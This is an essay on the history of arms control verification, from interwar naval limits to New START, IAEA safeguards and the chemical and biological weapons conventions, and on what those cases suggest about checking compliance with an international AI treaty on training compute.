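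This dilemma helps explain why the great powers limited battleships between the world wars but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could keep track of battleships, but a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. France would not accept limits on aircraft or troops without inspections, which Britain opposed partly because they would have shown how few munitions it had. The minister in charge of the navy worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have led France to stop trusting Britain's guarantee against Germany.

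Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add in *Dual Use Deception* that the dilemma is worse for some technologies than for others. Inspections have to be more thorough if a technology's military and civilian versions look alike. They also reveal more if armed forces and industry use the technology for many purposes, because an inspector who comes to check one weapon will see others.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
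|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions look different | Long-range missiles since about 1970: several treaties | Warships and combat aircraft: treaties that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Military and civilian versions look alike | Nuclear and chemical technology: treaties with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, space technology: almost no treaties |

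Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies by whether their military and civilian versions look alike and whether they have many uses. Five met both conditions, and the only agreement on any of those five was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join this group and consider the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable.

Their classification leaves room for judgment. Industry uses chemicals widely, but Vaynman and Volpe count chemical technology as having few uses because chemical weapons had only a small role in armed forces. Their argument applies best to rules on military AI. A cap on all large training runs would avoid part of the problem, because inspectors would not have to tell military runs from civilian ones.

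Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1920s. A ban on making all motor vehicles, even civilian ones, would have been easier to check than a limit on military vehicles, but it would have done far too much damage to the civilian economy. A training cap is a milder version of this tradeoff. It would be easier to check because it would also stop useful civilian work, but inspectors would still come close to company and military secrets.

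### Counting missiles

Under SALT I and the ABM Treaty, each superpower counted the other's launchers with its own satellites instead of sending inspectors. An American proposal to freeze missile numbers had failed in the 1960s because the United States wanted inspections and the Soviet Union refused them. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the later success.

Vaynman and Volpe emphasize changes in the missiles more, although Vaynman worked on both studies. In the early 1960s, Soviet military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch pads, so American intelligence could easily tell them apart. The two explanations complement each other, because a satellite photograph is useful only if the forbidden object looks different from the permitted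 one.

The INF Treaty covered smaller missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night and escape the satellites. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then decided it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own weapons plants on those terms. The final treaty limited inspections to listed sites. Soviet leaders agreed after concluding that their generals were mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence. This fits Vaynman's argument in a 2026 book that political change at home can lead governments that expect deception to risk a closely inspected agreement.

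The treaty banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which had a longer range. The SS-25 travelled in a sealed canister, and American negotiators feared that the Soviet Union could hide an SS-20 inside one. But the SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 only one. Warheads give off neutrons, and three produce a different pattern from one, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring radiation outside the canister.

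The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how these inspections worked. In the summer of 1989 an American team took reference readings at one base of each type. If a later reading differed from the reference by more than 50 percent, the Soviet side had to open the canister. Inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened, whatever the readings were. Both governments could accept the measurements because they revealed the number of warheads but little about their design.

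*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) recounts that for thirteen years, about thirty American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in the Urals and checked every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. The treaty survived a rare low point in March 1990, when a missile left Votkinsk by rail during a dispute over an American X-ray scanner (Lifflander 2015).

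A later dispute did much more damage. INF inspections ended in 2001, and from 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) quotes the official finding that the missile's range fell within the ban. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister and said the missile could fly only 480 km, 20 km short of the banned range, but no one could confirm that by looking at the canister.

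In *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) partly blame the treaty's collapse on the two governments' failure to fully use its private commission for disputes. That may be right, but a commission can do little if one side is determined to keep a banned missile.

New START had more modest inspections, and each side could make 18 a year. Ten took place at bases with deployed missiles, where inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the host could cover the warheads as long as inspectors could still count them. If the host declared that an object was not nuclear, inspectors could check it with a neutron detector. *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) describes American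 inspectors' first use of a new model of the detector in Russia.

The United States and Russia made 328 inspections under New START, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to resume them. In *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023), the Deep Cuts Commission expected that satellites would still count missiles and bombers well, but that confidence about warheads would decline.

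The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START* quotes an American assessment from January 2025. Officials had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits in 2024, but thought it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year. A few warheads above the limit of 1,550 hardly matter, but one extra training run could matter a great deal if it produced a much more dangerous AI system. An AI treaty might therefore need to detect smaller violations than New START did.

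### Nuclear material and Iraq's hidden programme

IAEA safeguards begin with a government's own declaration of its nuclear material. The agency carries out about 3,000 checks a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive.

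Civilian and military nuclear plants look much alike, but inspecting them reveals little about a country's tanks, aircraft or troops. Vaynman and Volpe think this is why so many governments accepted safeguards. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. But they also realised that inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack by showing that West Germany was not building a bomb.

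Before 1991, IAEA inspectors mainly checked the material and sites that governments had declared. They regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, while Iraqi scientists worked on a weapons programme in other buildings there and at secret sites elsewhere. The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. In response, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, a stricter inspection agreement that it approved in 1997. Governments that accept it must report more of their nuclear industry and admit inspectors to more places. They must also give inspectors multiple-entry visas, so that they cannot delay inspections by processing a new application for each visit.

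Baker finds no known major failure of safeguards with the Additional Protocol, or of the INF, START and New START inspection systems. Weaker systems repeatedly missed secret nuclear sites, though each of the weapons programmes involved became known or ended before it produced a bomb. The record is good, but only a few governments are known to have attempted serious violations under the stronger systems, and violations that were never detected would not appear in it.

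Iraq also shows how a government with no weapons programme to hide can look guilty. During the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at his Special Security Office, which concealed weapons work and also protected him. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman argue that he resisted because he feared for his life, not because he still had a weapons programme. Senior American officials took his resistance as evidence that he had one.

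The American government had other reasons to want Saddam Hussein gone, so Coe and Vaynman go too far in concluding that full inspections would have prevented the 2003 war. But their account does weaken the case for a common proposal for easing the dilemma, which is to have a neutral organisation inspect and report only whether a state is complying. A government will not trust such an organisation if it expects its enemy's spies to join the inspection team.

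### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has about a hundred inspectors. They watched its members destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, the last of which the United States destroyed in July 2023. The inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have peaceful uses. One ingredient of mustard gas, for example, also goes into ink for ballpoint pens.

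Chemical companies helped design these inspections in the 1980s and let governments test them in their plants. The companies wanted to show they were not making weapons, but Vaynman and Volpe note that they also pressed for limits to protect trade secrets. During a challenge inspection, which any member can request at short notice, the host may cover sensitive equipment. Inspectors can set their instruments to identify only the chemicals on the treaty's lists, so a company can show that a sample contains no nerve agent without revealing what else is in it.

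No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In 2020 the inspectorate's investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017. Even then, no member requested a challenge inspection. A government that requests one may have to reveal its intelligence sources, and it will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that members do not use challenge inspections when a great power protects the suspect. They suggest that unusual readings from AI data centres should trigger inspections automatically. Governments would then not have to make an accusation, but cheats would try to keep their readings just below the level that triggers an inspection.

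The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention. Soon after signing in 1972, it expanded a secret weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in supposedly civilian institutes. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and outside experts argued about the cause for more than a decade.

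A defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, revealed much of the programme to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited four Soviet institutes in January 1991 and left convinced that the programme was real, although their hosts denied it. President Boris Yeltsin admitted that it existed in 1992. The experts could evidently recognise the work on site, but they needed an insider to tell them where to look.

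Governments later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would not catch cheats but might expose commercial secrets and American defences against biological attack. Coe and Vaynman describe the same dilemma.

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. START I received 59, New START 57, the INF Treaty 54 and the Biological Weapons Convention 19. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose and measure how thorough the rules were, not how many cheats they caught. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored only about 14 points higher on average. Treaties with many members tended to have weaker rules than treaties between the two superpowers, even for equally dangerous weapons.

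### What random checks can find

Inspectors rarely need to check everything. Suppose an AI treaty lets them check server racks, the cabinets that hold a data centre's chips, and 5 percent of the declared racks violate its rules. If the inspectors choose 60 racks at random, the chance that all 60 comply is 0.95 to the power of 60, or just under 5 percent. They will therefore find at least one violation about 95 percent of the time, even at a site with thousands of racks.

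Smaller violations are much harder to find. If only 1 percent of the racks are breaking the rules, inspectors who sample 60 have about a 45 percent chance of finding one, and they need to sample about 300 to reach 95 percent. If inspectors fail to recognise half the violations in the racks they check, their chance of finding one with a sample of 60 and a 5 percent violation rate falls from 95 to 78 percent.

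Repeated inspections make cheating easier to detect. A New START inspector who opened a single missile would have had a 5 percent chance of catching a country that had overloaded 5 percent of its missiles. The chance would have risen to 40 percent with ten inspections and to 92 percent with fifty inspections over five years.

These checks would not reveal undeclared sites. A government could pass every random check and keep another 10,000 chips in a building that is not on the list, much as Iraq kept its secret work out of its declarations. To find that building, inspectors would need satellite images, an informant, or records of how many chips manufacturers had made and sold.

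### What inspectors could check in AI

Only a few companies make the chips, so Scher and Thiergart would track them from the factory rather than rely on spotting secret data centres. Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were being used for. The table combines Scher and Thiergart's estimates with those in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rates 20 methods, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

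| What to check | Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Inspectors count them and install cameras | Possible now, with access | Misses undeclared chips |
| Location of chips | Distant servers time how quickly a chip replies | Needs more secure chips | A thief who extracts the chip's secret key can fake its location |
| Power use | Meters on site; infrared images from outside | Possible now for rough estimates | Other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, looks similar |
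| Type of activity | Software recognises training from power use and network traffic | Possible now if the owner cooperates | No one has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
| Operations performed | A tamper-resistant counter in each chip | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread | Most existing chips would need replacing |
| Data passing between chips | A device on the network cables | Needs research, but could fit existing chips | Both sides must trust the device |
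| Training records | Inspectors rerun parts of a training run | Needs research and a computer that both sides trust | A developer might forge records that pass |
| What employees know | Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Possible now | Loyal or frightened employees may say nothing |

If chip companies started developing tamper-resistant counters in January 2027, the estimates in the table imply that it would take until sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034 for enough chips to have them.

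Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler method that inspectors could use sooner. During training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, but a chip answering a user's question sends out only text. Inspectors could therefore let 128 chips communicate freely as a group but restrict the group's connection to the outside. The group could still serve users but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment but not access to the company's code.

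Training records would allow what researchers call compute accounting. A data centre would list everything its chips had done, inspectors would check parts of the list, and the owner would show that too little computing time remained for a forbidden run. How hard this is depends heavily on the treaty's limit for a training run. At a site with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, a secret run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy every chip for almost four months and would be hard to hide. A run of 10²⁴, the limit in the MIRI draft, would take only 28 hours. To rule out one such run in a year, inspectors would have to account for about 99.7 percent of the site's capacity, and a power meter with an error of even 1 percent would be too imprecise.

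To check compliance without revealing secrets, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed instruments between 1996 and 2002 that could confirm that an object contained weapons-grade plutonium while hiding its other properties. Mayhew and colleagues recount that the project lost political support before the partners had worked out how to prove that no one had tampered with the equipment. An AI monitoring device would raise the same question, because the host would worry that it was leaking secrets and the inspectors would worry that the host had rigged it.

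### Baker's conditional optimism

Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification is the most careful historical case for optimism about checking an AI treaty. He considered only the training of AI models with thousands of specialised chips. He also assumed that governments would prepare by developing secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing private data, and by setting up a limited monitoring system that they could expand quickly. He thought that, with those preparations, the foreseeable problems would be no harder than ones governments had already managed.

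His precedents support this. Almost all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases. The strongest inspection systems also grew out of weaker ones. The superpowers allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of the long-range missiles on which their security depended more.

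Three years later, the preparations have not gone far. Most of the less intrusive methods in the table still need development, and the United States and China have no joint monitoring system to expand. Baker's argument is therefore still about what governments could do.

His later work with Kulp and others is much more technical but keeps the condition. They describe six "layers" of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They found a plausible way to address every problem they identified, but expect that cheats could get around the first three layers until engineers make substantial progress. The other three could offer some assurance with little preparation.

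Several layers of verification help most if they fail independently. If whistleblowers, interviews and spies each had an independent 50 percent chance of exposing a secret project, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 88 percent. But a government that gave the work to a few carefully chosen people on an isolated military base could weaken all three. The Soviet biological programme stayed largely hidden for more than 15 years even though it employed tens of thousands of people.

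### Ways around a limit on computing

Cheating would also become easier to hide as training requires fewer chips. Inspectors might be able to detect a run that needs 10,000 chips, but if the same result later needs 1,000, a government could hide them in an ordinary office building. If a treaty body lowered the limit in response, it would have to watch many more sites, including those of universities and small companies. Developers could also build on an existing model instead of training one from scratch.

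Developers may also be able to split a training run across many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that separate groups of about 5,000 chips might train a large model together, and that a government trying to evade a treaty would have good reason to do this. A customer could also rent chips from several cloud companies so that none of them saw the whole run. Cloud companies already keep detailed billing records, but someone would have to combine them across companies and countries. Limits on outside connections would make distributed training harder at declared sites, though new training methods that require less communication would make those limits less effective.

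Copied models are harder to detect than training runs, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. Training produces a set of numbers called weights. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up about a terabyte and fit on a pocket-sized drive. A file doesn't give off radiation as plutonium does, and it is easier to move unseen than a missile. If someone stole the weights before a treaty began, inspectors could count every large data centre in the world correctly and still not know who had the model.

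Even with full access to a model, inspectors might not know whether it was dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI inspectors would have no equivalent of the INF Treaty's radiation readings. Researchers can test a model's abilities, but they cannot yet read its weights well enough to settle disputes between experts, let alone governments. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors could prove a developer had stayed below a computing limit without knowing whether the limit made anyone safer.

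Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments should restrict what others do with AI instead of what they possess. That would suit a ban on certain cyberattacks, whose effects a victim may be able to see, but not a treaty against losing control of an AI system, because by the time the effects were visible it might be too late to respond.

Because AI is privately owned, a government could comply in good faith while one of its companies cheated, a possibility that hardly arose with nuclear missiles. AI companies would also have more to lose from a leak than most chemical manufacturers did, because a rival with a copy of the weights would not need to build the product itself.

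An inspectorate would have trouble competing with frontier AI companies for staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who work on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

Companies might cooperate if they gained something from it, as chemical manufacturers did when they helped write the inspection rules that now apply to them. Baker and colleagues suggest that American officials might allow AI chip sales they now forbid if they could check how foreign customers used the chips. Chip companies would then profit from making their products easier to inspect.
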